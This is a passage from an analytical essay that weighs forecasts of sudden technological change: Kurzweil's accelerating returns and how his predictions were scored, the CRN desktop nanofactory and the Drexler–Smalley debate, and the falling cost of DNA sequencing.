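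He gave a mathematical version in an online exchange with the philosopher Max More, published as *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to power:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, so d*W*/d*t* = *abW*

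Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then added spending on computers, *N*, which also grows exponentially. If *N* = e^(*gt*), knowledge grows at the speed *abNW*, and the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*ab*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil printed simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly, but the correct solution has the property he claimed.) He said the historical data showed the same pattern, with computing power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002.

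The equations are very sensitive to their assumptions. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil that inventions often multiply one another's effects, so power should grow faster than knowledge. If power grows as the square of knowledge, it becomes infinite at a fixed date, as on the hyperbola for the Royal Navy's warships. Kurzweil concluded that whether growth was very fast or infinite depended on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". The equations therefore usefully illustrate how feedback could work, but they give little reason to believe that it does work that way.

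To compare computers with brains, Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each making 200 calculations a second). On his fitted curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He noted that an error of several orders of magnitude in the estimate would shift the date by only a few years, which is true if the price of computing keeps falling as fast as his curve predicts.

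The rest of Kurzweil's argument is inference. He thought scientists would understand the brain well enough by 2029 to recreate its abilities, because they had already modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions and knowledge was growing exponentially. He dated the singularity itself to about 2045. Yet he told More that the productivity of software development doubled only about every six years. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold from 2002 to 2029, while hardware that doubles every year would improve more than 100-million-fold. If human-level AI depends mainly on programmers' ingenuity, the hardware trend is of very little use in predicting when it will arrive. Kurzweil expected the study of the brain to supply the missing software, but he had nothing like the century of data on brain research that he had on hardware.

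### The critics

At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Norvig objected that world output and life expectancy had risen at steady rates for a century. He was questioning the step from accelerating progress in computing to accelerating progress in everything else. Bailey reports the growth figure as 1.6% a year for global GDP, though it is more plausible as growth per head. Kurzweil replied that he was mostly talking about information technology, which was a large concession because most of the economy was not accelerating at the time.

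He also replied that GDP misses improvements in quality. Bailey's example is the Apple II computer, which cost $2,275 in 1977 with 48 kilobytes of memory, while a far better iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. The complaint is fair, but these omissions could hide an acceleration only if statisticians missed more growth each year. If they miss the same amount every year, the true growth rate is higher but just as steady. The formal tests of economic growth discussed later bear on this question.

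The argument about product quality also doesn't apply to life expectancy, which isn't measured in dollars. Kurzweil later said that medicine had progressed only linearly because it relied on accidental discoveries, but that the genome had now made it an information technology. He similarly dismissed a joke about razors with ever more blades because razors are not an information technology. Limiting the law to information technologies protects it from silly counterexamples, but lets Kurzweil decide when a field counts as one. By this reasoning, Norvig's century of data is not evidence against the law, because medicine has only just become an information technology.

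Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, made a more specific attack in *Singular Simplicity* on extending Moore's law to other fields. He argued that the law had predicted semiconductors so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums keeping to it. His example was devices that let people send signals from the brain to a computer. Users managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit. Removing that obstacle would require far more knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain, and no one could tell from the trend in transmission speed when that knowledge would be available.

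Nordmann also denied that progress had accelerated at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. This argument is weaker because it depends on which changes are listed. One reader replied with dozens of inventions that had changed lives since about 1957, including magnetic resonance imaging, container shipping and mobile phones. Another complained that Nordmann's illustrated timeline showed the light bulb much larger than the personal computer. Attempts to show acceleration by counting milestones have the same problem. The drop in child mortality is at least a measurement, though a fall of 80% leaves little room for another of the same size.

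The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted much more of Kurzweil's outlook. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), he wrote that uploading minds and building superintelligent machines were compatible with known physics, but he doubted that either would happen by 2045, or even by 2300. He thought progress in transport and energy had slowed, and he was less confident than Kurzweil that the curves would continue through wars and disasters. His main reason came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how far away the solution is. He thought it better to work on easier questions that somebody must answer first. When pressed for a guess, he said human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", but he allowed for surprises.

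Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Aaronson's post that this guess confused ignorance with knowledge. A problem feels very hard to people who do not know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or five hundred. He said that powered flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. He also criticized Kurzweil, saying that Moore's law would not work for AI because research breakthroughs are so hard to time. Yudkowsky seems right about both. Aaronson's argument is as good a reason to distrust "centuries or millennia" as it is to distrust a date of 2029.

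### How the predictions scored

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 have received very different marks. Kurzweil counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes the scoring as "difficult and contentious" and cites an earlier self-assessment in which he judged 102 of 108 predictions correct or essentially correct.

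Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, wanted an outside opinion, so he split the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forum Less Wrong and a futurology group on Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each rated statements in a random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that 42% of their 531 judgements were true or weakly true. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, but its result is less reliable because its members could choose which statements to judge.

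Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions about 2019. This time 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. Slashdot, a technology news site, gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Who judged | Year predicted | Statements | Wholly or largely right | Wholly or largely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with a further 12% partially correct |
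| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Most of the gap must come from how people read the wording of the predictions, not from the volunteers being stricter about dates. Armstrong had told them to accept anything that came true by the end of 2011, and Kurzweil's score is still 78% without credit for his 12 "essentially correct" predictions.

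For instance, Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. He marked this "essentially correct", counting the phone, camera and music player in a person's pockets and the laptop and printer on the desk, and adding that many of these devices contain more than one computer. He expected chips with several processing cores to take the total past a dozen very soon. A reader of Armstrong's results objected that a chip with several cores is still one computer. Kurzweil's count is possible, but few people who read the prediction in 1999 would have thought it described someone at a desk with a phone and a printer.

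Armstrong's instructions ruled out this kind of reading. He told the volunteers that a prediction must be something a person in 1999 could have used to make a profit, and that they should not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. This seems the right test for a forecast. Kurzweil may still have lost some points he deserved because, as another reader pointed out, the volunteers may not have known about new products that already existed.

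The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore received half marks even though intelligent roads did not exist, because local roads were still conventional.

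The sharpest numerical dispute was about supercomputers. Kurzweil had predicted that a top machine would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil replied that it was only a few years off, since IBM was building such a machine for 2012. That machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer then running, a gap of about three doublings, or three years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year. The critic was measuring the error in speed and Kurzweil was measuring it in years, and on a steep exponential a large shortfall in speed amounts to a short delay.

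The predictions for 2019 were less open to interpretation. Kurzweil had written that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn at the eyes, and every assessor who judged this prediction called it false. The assessors also unanimously rejected his prediction that a fully convincing virtual sense of touch would be widely available. They gave one of their highest ratings to his prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost every move they made, which was far from obvious in 1999. Some answers could have changed if the exercise had taken place a few months later, because the pandemic moved most meetings and teaching online in 2020, but Armstrong had asked for judgements about 2019 itself.

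Even the volunteers' score for 2009 is hard to judge, because nobody put a rival forecaster's predictions from 1999 through the same process, and no one knows what share a well-informed guesser would have got right. The predictions also overlap. A reader of Armstrong's results noted that one forecast about the growth of computing power can appear as separate forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and programs, which tend to succeed or fail together. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The poor self-assessment is worrying for his later forecasts, since Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*, a review of several futurists' records, found that the more accurate futurists tended to have learned from their past errors.

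At the 2007 Summit, Peter Voss predicted that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years. That forecast is much easier to score, and it had failed by September 2017. Bailey doesn't report how Voss defined AI, but Voss asked the audience to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 PhD scientists working day and night on ageing, and nothing like that existed by then. Voss was developing AI himself, and Bailey mentions no trend behind his date. The failure is therefore evidence against trusting a confident developer's forecast, but it has little bearing on accelerating returns.

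### Late predictions and the trend behind them

Some of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil was basically right but early, and that many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. Nobody seems to have tested this with the same method. If it is correct, Kurzweil deserves more credit for foresight, but his theory of accelerating returns looks weaker, because the progress he expected in ten years took twenty. The theory implied that the second decade would bring roughly twice as much progress as the first.

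Kurzweil's dated predictions depended on three estimates: how fast computers would improve, what engineers would do with them, and how soon people would buy the results. A late prediction does not by itself show which estimate was wrong. In 2002, More had warned him about the third. More accepted the curves for computing but noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they visibly raised productivity in the mid-1990s, because firms had to reorganise first. He thought such delays might set progress back by two years or by twenty. The missed predictions about virtual reality and everyday habits are consistent with slow adoption, but they do not show whether the hardware improved as fast as Kurzweil expected.

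The hardware can be roughly checked separately. Kurzweil's fitted formula from 2002 gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000 and about 550 trillion in 2019. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a sceptic's blog, considers an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion operations a second. That is roughly 1 trillion for $1,000, or about 1/500 of the formula's figure. Other computers offered better value, and the word "calculation" is vague, but even a machine with ten times the performance for the money would have reached only about 1/50 of that figure.

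This shortfall is still consistent with exponential growth. Going from 2.5 billion to 1 trillion in 19 years means doubling about every 2.2 years, or about every 19 months with the cheaper machine. Both rates are impressive, and a sceptic who expected computing to stall in 2000 would have been badly wrong. But Kurzweil's formula required a doubling about every 13 months. This thin evidence suggests that growth remained exponential but its rate did not increase, which is a serious problem for a law of accelerating returns.

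Kurzweil's most famous date is 2029, which is still about three years away. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. The $20,000 stake will go to the winner's chosen foundation. Kurzweil has argued that if a machine passes in 2033, Kapor will win the bet but Kurzweil's vision will be "essentially correct", because his critics thought it would take centuries if it happened at all. That is a reasonable defense of a forecast made so far ahead, but a poor one of his predictions for 2009, because he made them only ten years ahead and a delay of a few years is a large part of that period.

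A success in 2029 would not prove the theory either. In 2020, one of Armstrong's readers thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Carbon nanotube chips showed no sign of arriving, while speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks had come true, many of them only in the previous few years. The reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted these advances by extending trends in the methods of the time. If that is right, Kurzweil's most accurate predictions were mostly guesses about software, and he was least accurate about hardware even though he had a curve to extend.

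## The desktop nanofactory

Kurzweil could extrapolate from a century of data on computers, but there was no such data for molecular manufacturing because nobody had done it. Treder's organisation, CRN, thought this technology was the most likely source of sudden change, and based its argument on physics and engineering instead. It reasoned that if a machine could build things out of single molecules, including copies of itself, one success in a laboratory might put factories on desktops within weeks.

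### One machine that copies itself

Chemists usually mix molecules and let them react through random collisions. In molecular manufacturing, a tiny machine would hold a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool and press it against a chosen spot on the object under construction, so that a bond forms only there. Chris Phoenix, CRN's director of research, called this machine a fabricator. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, do something similar, but each is suited to its own reaction. Phoenix explained to Rawstern (2003), in *All About Bootstrapping*, that a computer would choose the fabricator's reactions and that the machine would work in a vacuum rather than in water.

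A single fabricator would be nearly useless. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, notes that even placing a million atoms a second, it would need more than a billion years to build one gram of material. The proposal therefore depends on fabricators building more fabricators.

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who originated the idea, estimated in 1986 how fast self-replicating machines might multiply, in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). He imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, copying itself in 1,000 seconds. Alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, their number would double 36 times in the same period, to more than 68 billion. Drexler wrote that in less than a day they would weigh a ton.

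This is easy to check. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts a similar billion-atom machine at about 10 gigadaltons, which is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The number of doublings needed to reach a tonne is:

log₂[1,000 ÷ (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷)] ≈ 66

At Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds per copy, the machines would take about 18 hours to double 66 times and reach a total mass of a tonne. They would take eight days if each copy took three hours, and eleven weeks if it took 28 hours. The change would therefore still be sudden if copying were a hundred times slower than Drexler's figure.

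The calculation is much more sensitive to copying errors. Suppose one misplaced atom ruins a copy, and a ruined copy wastes 1,000 seconds but does no other harm.

| One misplaced atom in every | Copies that work | Time to reach a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 90% | 20 hours |
| 1 billion | 37% | 40 hours |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 32 years |

Between the last two rows, errors become ten times more common and the time increases about 7,000-fold. Some misplaced atoms would do no damage, so the real limit would be less strict. Phoenix started from a design by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in which the machine could not detect its own errors. He thought it needed an error rate better than one in 25 million, and probably close to one in a billion. Drexler had calculated that for many reactions, errors would be rarer than damage from background radiation. But nobody could measure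 a fabricator's error rate, because no fabricator existed.

Copying also uses up materials and energy. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, where it would have to stop when the chemicals ran out, as bacteria do. Phoenix estimated that his own design would use about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, the last doubling on the way to a tonne, which adds half a tonne in under 17 minutes, would draw about 250 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Phoenix left the cost of the feedstock (the supply of molecules) open until somebody had designed a fabricator.

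### From fabricator to factory

Phoenix proposed to fix a vast number of fabricators inside a box about a metre wide, rather than let them float free. Each would make a block 200 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Larger machinery would join eight blocks into one twice as wide, then join eight of those, and so on up to a ten-centimetre cube weighing up to 4 kilograms. Background radiation would disable some fabricators, so each group of 8,192 would have 4,930 spares. A run would take about three hours, an estimate Phoenix called "plausible, though not defensible".

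Each machine would build one about twice as big, through some sixty sizes, from the first fabricator to the full-sized factory. Phoenix estimated that this would take 250 to 300 runs, or about 40 days, if every design worked the first time. If engineers needed a month to correct each size, it would take five years. Kaehler had argued in 1996 that the need to test each new product would prevent a sudden disruption. Phoenix replied that most of the sizes need little new engineering and take only hours to build, so fixing them would be more like debugging software than rebuilding machinery. This is a fair answer, but large software projects often finish late.

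A bigger uncertainty is how hard it would be to build the first working fabricator, which must exist before the 40 days can begin. Phoenix assumed one and acknowledged that his paper did not address the difficulty of making it. He was describing a threshold effect, with that first fabricator as the threshold.

The nanofactory's social effects would follow from its ability to copy itself. Phoenix told Rawstern that smugglers would need to get only one across a border, because it could build as many more as black-market buyers wanted. He also thought governments would have no time to make policy once the first fabricator worked. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed severe economic disruption, oppressive government and a fast arms race leading to global war among the dangers.

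### The Center's dates and the replies

The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that in August 2003 Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. In November he told Rawstern that a programme like the Manhattan Project could probably produce a fabricator in four or five years and a nanofactory about three months later, and that CRN expected someone to have done it before 2015. He also expected the cost to fall, so that a project started in 2010 would take three years and well under a billion dollars, which a company could afford.

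In 2007 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) gathered more than fifty people from six continents for online workshops, which produced the eight scenarios in *Nano Tomorrows*. The organisers gave participants one guideline, to expect the nanofactory no later than 2022. CRN said the scenarios were not predictions and admitted that fifteen years was "arguably optimistic", but it also wrote that recent events suggested the technology would arrive relatively soon. Treder and Phoenix wrote more cautiously in *Small Machines, Big Choices* that the time needed was "not yet known".

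Treder had already heard doubts about the 15-year timeline when he toured Australia in 2006. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation collected responses from people in the field. Christine quoted them in *Nanotechnology desktop factories timing debated*, a post on the blog of the Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas. William Price, professor of nanotechnology at the University of Western Sydney, thought desktop factories might be possible, but not within 15 years. Chennupati Jagadish of the Australian Research Council Nanotechnology Network said they would take 30 or 40 years, if they were possible at all. Ned Seeman of New York University, who worked on self-assembling DNA machines, called the idea "wildly optimistic" because nobody had demonstrated most of the basic principles, though he allowed that anything was possible in 100 years. Peter Binks of Nanotechnology Victoria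 said his organisation did not "yet buy into the idea" but did not dismiss it.

Binks's organisation and Jagadish's network were both sponsoring the tour, so these were not hostile critics. Christine was encouraged. She remembered when the usual estimate had been "never", and then "centuries", and joked that the estimates might be falling exponentially.

Official forecasters expected something less specific at about the same time. Mihail Roco, senior adviser for nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation, wrote in Scientific American that "molecular nanosystems" would appear after 2015 to 2020. He meant networks in which single molecules act as separate devices, as proteins do in a cell, but faster and in a wider range of environments. He did not mention self-copying machines or desktop factories. His forecast had no end date, so it is hard to score.

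The other forecasts are easier to judge. As of October 2026, there is still no nanofactory or fabricator that can copy itself. Phoenix was wrong about 2015, and the latest date in the 2007 scenarios passed four years ago. Price was right. Jagadish's estimate runs to 2046 and Phoenix's looser one to 2033, so both could still come true. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty and disease. That decade has just over three years left.

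### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and rigid gears

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules known as buckyballs. Smalley said that the fingers of any manipulator would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off at the right moment. The Foresight Institute says that he thought putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", and that Drexler replied in an April 2003 open letter that nobody had ever proposed them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented their final exchange in Chemical & Engineering News that December.

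According to Foresight, Smalley accepted in that exchange that a machine could do precise chemistry with tools resembling enzymes or ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. Foresight sided with Drexler, but even by its account Smalley conceded little. Cells use these tools in water to make biological molecules, whereas Phoenix's fabricator was supposed to build diamond in a vacuum.

Drexler's sympathisers said he had won. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) quotes Phoenix's conclusion that Smalley had failed to show why the technology could not work, and The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review for what became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes two sceptical physicists who partly agreed. Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield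 did not think Smalley had delivered the "killer blow" that sceptics hoped for. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham thought Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the proposal and that his objections to its chemistry were flawed.

Jones's objection is harder to answer. Drexler's designs use tiny versions of familiar rigid parts, such as gears, shafts and bearings. But at the nanometre scale, surrounding molecules constantly batter every part, an effect called Brownian motion, and surfaces cling to each other strongly. Living cells cope by using soft parts that assemble themselves and motors that exploit the battering. Cells therefore show that nanoscale machines are possible, but they are much weaker evidence that diamond gearboxes would work. Jones wrote in 2008 that nobody knew whether complex rigid machinery could survive at that scale. He thought its economic importance would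 be "virtually nil" if it worked only in the cold and in a vacuum.

The point about the vacuum is too strong, because a nanofactory could maintain a vacuum inside its casing, as Phoenix's design did, and still produce solid objects for use outside. The doubt about rigid machinery is more serious, because Phoenix relied on calculations indicating that Merkle's device would be stiff enough to place molecules reliably at room temperature, and had no experiment showing that a whole machine of such parts would run.

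Jones also thought the technical dispute concealed a clash of ideologies. In Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology and visions of the future (part 2)* (2007), he wrote that accelerating change was "an article of faith" among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and that this tended to convince them that Drexler's nanotechnology would work. One reader replied that he had mistaken Kurzweil's opinions for everyone's. Jones may well have been right about some people's motives, but those motives don't affect whether the technology would work.

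In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that most scientists believed a mechanical self-copying nano-robot was impossible. They repeated Smalley's objections and added that Brownian motion would make the machine's positioning inaccurate. But as GiveWell notes, they were discussing a free-floating assembler that could make anything, and it is unclear how far their criticisms apply to a factory that makes a limited range of products from known feedstocks.

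The other body was the US National Research Council, which examined the subject at Congress's request in *A Matter of Size* (2006). GiveWell reports that the council's committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a forecast. The committee wrote that the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which turned out to be right, and with modern studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

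Both camps could find support in the report. CRN wrote that the Council had called for experimental research in support of molecular manufacturing, and the committee did recommend funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. Christine called the report as positive as one could reasonably expect. But the doubling argument depends on figures for error rates and speed, and the committee said no one could supply them.

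### After the roadmap

The following year, the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation, led work on a Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems, which attempted to plan the missing steps. The Waitt Family Foundation, Sun Microsystems and Zyvex Labs supported the work, and several US national laboratories helped. CRN's founders told Nanotechnology Now that they had set up a task force on policy in response. The organisers launched the roadmap at a conference in 2007. Somewhereville's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a speaker's account of the event, says that Phoenix blogged live throughout.

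Drexler later told GiveWell that the roadmap had little visible impact. He thought this might be because it lacked the right sponsors and some influential participants, its recommendations were diffuse, and nobody promoted them strongly.

Researchers were meanwhile pursuing two routes, which GiveWell calls "hard" and "soft". The hard route uses the extremely fine tips of scanning probe microscopes to pick up and place single atoms. IBM researchers had already spelled out their company's name in atoms this way. By 2003 experimenters had also moved chosen atoms by mechanical force alone, and Merkle and Robert Freitas had published a theoretical analysis of a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Phoenix's fabricator would have to build diamond in this way, a process called diamond mechanosynthesis.

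Moriarty, who works with these microscopes, accepted in 2011 that mechanical force could drive the chemistry of single atoms, but he doubted that anyone could extend the method to arbitrary materials or to objects large enough to see. In 2014 he told GiveWell that researchers might be able to build small three-dimensional particles atom by atom in about thirty years, which he called optimistic. He thought it extremely unlikely that advanced manufacturing would come sooner. By that estimate, even the small particles would not arrive until the 2040s, whereas Phoenix had expected a complete factory by 2015.

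On the soft route, researchers design biological molecules that assemble themselves in water. In DNA origami, for example, strands of DNA come together to form a planned three-dimensional shape. Chemists can control the structure precisely without mechanical manipulators, but the result is a molecular object rather than a programmable factory.

Drexler favours starting with the soft route. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he would first make a kind of 3D printer out of biological molecules. Tiny motors would move its head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface so that building blocks drifting in the water could attach there. The printer would then help build stiffer machines, which would build stiffer ones still, until a dry nanofactory became possible. Jones also prefers soft methods,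 but he thinks it is completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he admits that he cannot rule out such a path on specific technical grounds.

A decade after the roadmap, Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for the technology, did not exist and might not be feasible. They thought ribosomes, atom-moving microscopes and the molecular machines recognized by the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry made it more credible. The microscopes and molecular machines are real advances in controlling molecules, but none of the three is a general-purpose machine that builds another like itself, and the 40-day period can only start once such a machine exists.

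### Why there is no nanofactory

Smalley argued that the assembler was impossible, but he did not persuade even sceptics such as Moriarty. In 2015, GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of its feasibility. Adam Marblestone, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised on GiveWell's review, said that nobody had disproved the basic idea of programmable manufacturing with atomic precision, though many details of Drexler's vision might turn out to be wrong. That was also roughly the National Research Council's position, and it still seems correct.

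Drexler blames neglect for the lack of progress. He told GiveWell that people misunderstood the proposal and that laboratories were working on shorter-term problems. He thought success within ten years would be hard to rule out given agreement on a path and enough money, but he did not expect it without such a programme. The money was missing. The US government's 2015 budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but GiveWell found no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to the subject, had total revenue of $2,194 in 2013.

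Jones thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. He says many groups have studied surfaces, single molecules and diamond films, with results that bear directly on Drexler's designs, although nobody funded the work under Drexler's name. He also says funders once backed research on moving atoms, but cut back when it didn't produce the advances they had hoped for. Yet he thinks that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably lead to progress, so he and Drexler agree that more money would help.

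Lack of funding is a better excuse for Drexler than for CRN. Drexler's ten years depended on a programme that nobody started. CRN's Phoenix predicted that someone would do the work, because the rewards were so large and the cost was falling so fast that an ordinary company could afford it by 2010. He was wrong about how much governments and companies would want the technology if it was feasible, or about the engineering if it was much harder than he thought.

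There is also less reason now to expect the change to come without warning. Most of the people GiveWell interviewed thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise close observers of the field, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Drexler said observers would first see stiffer nanostructures and machines with more moving parts. Phoenix thought a secret project might take as little as ten years and give no warning, but Marblestone replied that outsiders would notice the missing chemicals, money and researchers. Even if Phoenix's estimate of 40 days is right, those days would follow years of visible work on the first fabricator.

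## Bioengineering: sequencing costs, protein structure and gene editing

Living cells already do much of what Phoenix wanted from a fabricator. They join molecules in a programmed order and copy themselves, so genetic engineers can start with working machinery and try to reprogram it. Treder also named genetic engineering as a possible catalyst, and unlike molecular manufacturing, it has since produced prices, test scores and patient numbers to compare with his idea.

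### Forecasts in 2007

The boldest forecast came from the physicist Freeman Dyson (2007), whose *Our Biotech Future* appeared in a magazine issue dated the same week as Treder's column. He predicted that biotechnology would enter people's homes and dominate the next fifty years at least as much as computers had dominated the previous fifty. Gardeners would design roses with do-it-yourself kits, and children would play games with real eggs and seeds. Crops with silicon leaves might use sunlight ten times as efficiently as ordinary plants.

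Dyson expected an enormous change, but spread over the fifty years to 2057, so he was not predicting a sudden break. Nineteen years into that period, Americans can buy a petunia that glows in the dark and hobbyists can edit bacteria with a mail-order kit, but breeders do not yet use genetic engineering to design their own lizards.

The New York Review of Books (2007) printed a reply from the Kentucky writer Wendell Berry, who called such prophecies "sales talk" and asked how the rural poor would profit from genes that companies could patent. Dyson answered that he was promising new tools, not a cure-all. He also said it remained to be seen whether "personalized medicine", treatment tailored to a patient's genes, would succeed medically or financially.

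Three weeks before Dyson's issue, the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that its researchers had turned one species of bacterium into another (*JCVI Scientists Publish First Bacterial Genome Transplantation Changing One Species to Another*, 2007). *Genome transplantation in bacteria* (Lartigue, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes the method. The researchers used a chemical to get the complete DNA of *Mycoplasma mycoides* into cells of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. The transplanted DNA carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, which let them select the cells that had accepted it. Those cells contained the whole donor genome and no detectable trace of their original DNA.

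The next step was to transplant a genome that chemists had made from scratch. Edge's *Changing One Species to Another* (2007) included a forecast that a synthetic organism was "weeks and months, not years" away. In PhysOrg's *First genome transplant changes one species into another* (2007), John Glass, one of the researchers, said he envisioned new species of bacteria that would turn plant fibre into fuel.

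Rob Carlson, a physicist turned biotechnology analyst, had been collecting figures since 2000 on the cost of reading DNA (sequencing) and writing it (synthesis). His graphs became known as "Carlson curves", and people often compared them with Moore's law. Carlson (2005), in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, rejected the comparison and said the plots were not a quantitative prediction. He had to telephone laboratories for many of his numbers. Carlson (2022), in *DNA synthesis cost data*, recalls that one reviewer of his 2003 paper knew of no evidence that sequencing was improving exponentially, and that Dyson was very sceptical when he saw the early data.

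### How far sequencing jumped

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published what its sequencing centres spend since 2001, which makes it possible to check for a jump by the method described earlier for past technologies. A human-sized genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $8.9 million in July 2007. That is 3.4 halvings in 5.8 years, or one every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. By July 2008 the cost was about $750,000, another 3.6 halvings. At the old rate these would have taken 6.1 years, and they took one:

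3.57 halvings × 1.71 years − 1 year elapsed ≈ 5 years

By this calculation, the fall put sequencing five years ahead of its trend. But the result depends heavily on the dates used to set the trend. Costs fell more slowly between July 2004, when a genome cost about $19.9 million, and July 2007, halving every 2.6 years. Using only that period as the old trend gives a bigger jump.

| From July 2007 to | Cost of a genome | Years ahead of the 2001–2007 trend | Years ahead of the 2004–2007 trend |
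|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | $3.1 million | 2 | 3 |
| July 2008 | $750,000 | 5 | 8 |
| July 2011 | $10,500 | 13 | 21 |
| May 2022 | About $500 | 9 | 22 |

None of the figures for 2008 reaches the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity. The lead became large because costs fell unusually fast for about four years, so this was more a temporary change of slope than a single leap. After 2011 the cost halved about every two and a half years, close to the pace of 2004 to 2007.

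Extrapolating from the period when sequencing costs fell steeply would have given predictions that were too low. Physics Today (2010) reported a forecast of $1,000 genomes within a couple of years, but NHGRI's figure was still about $4,000 at the start of 2014.

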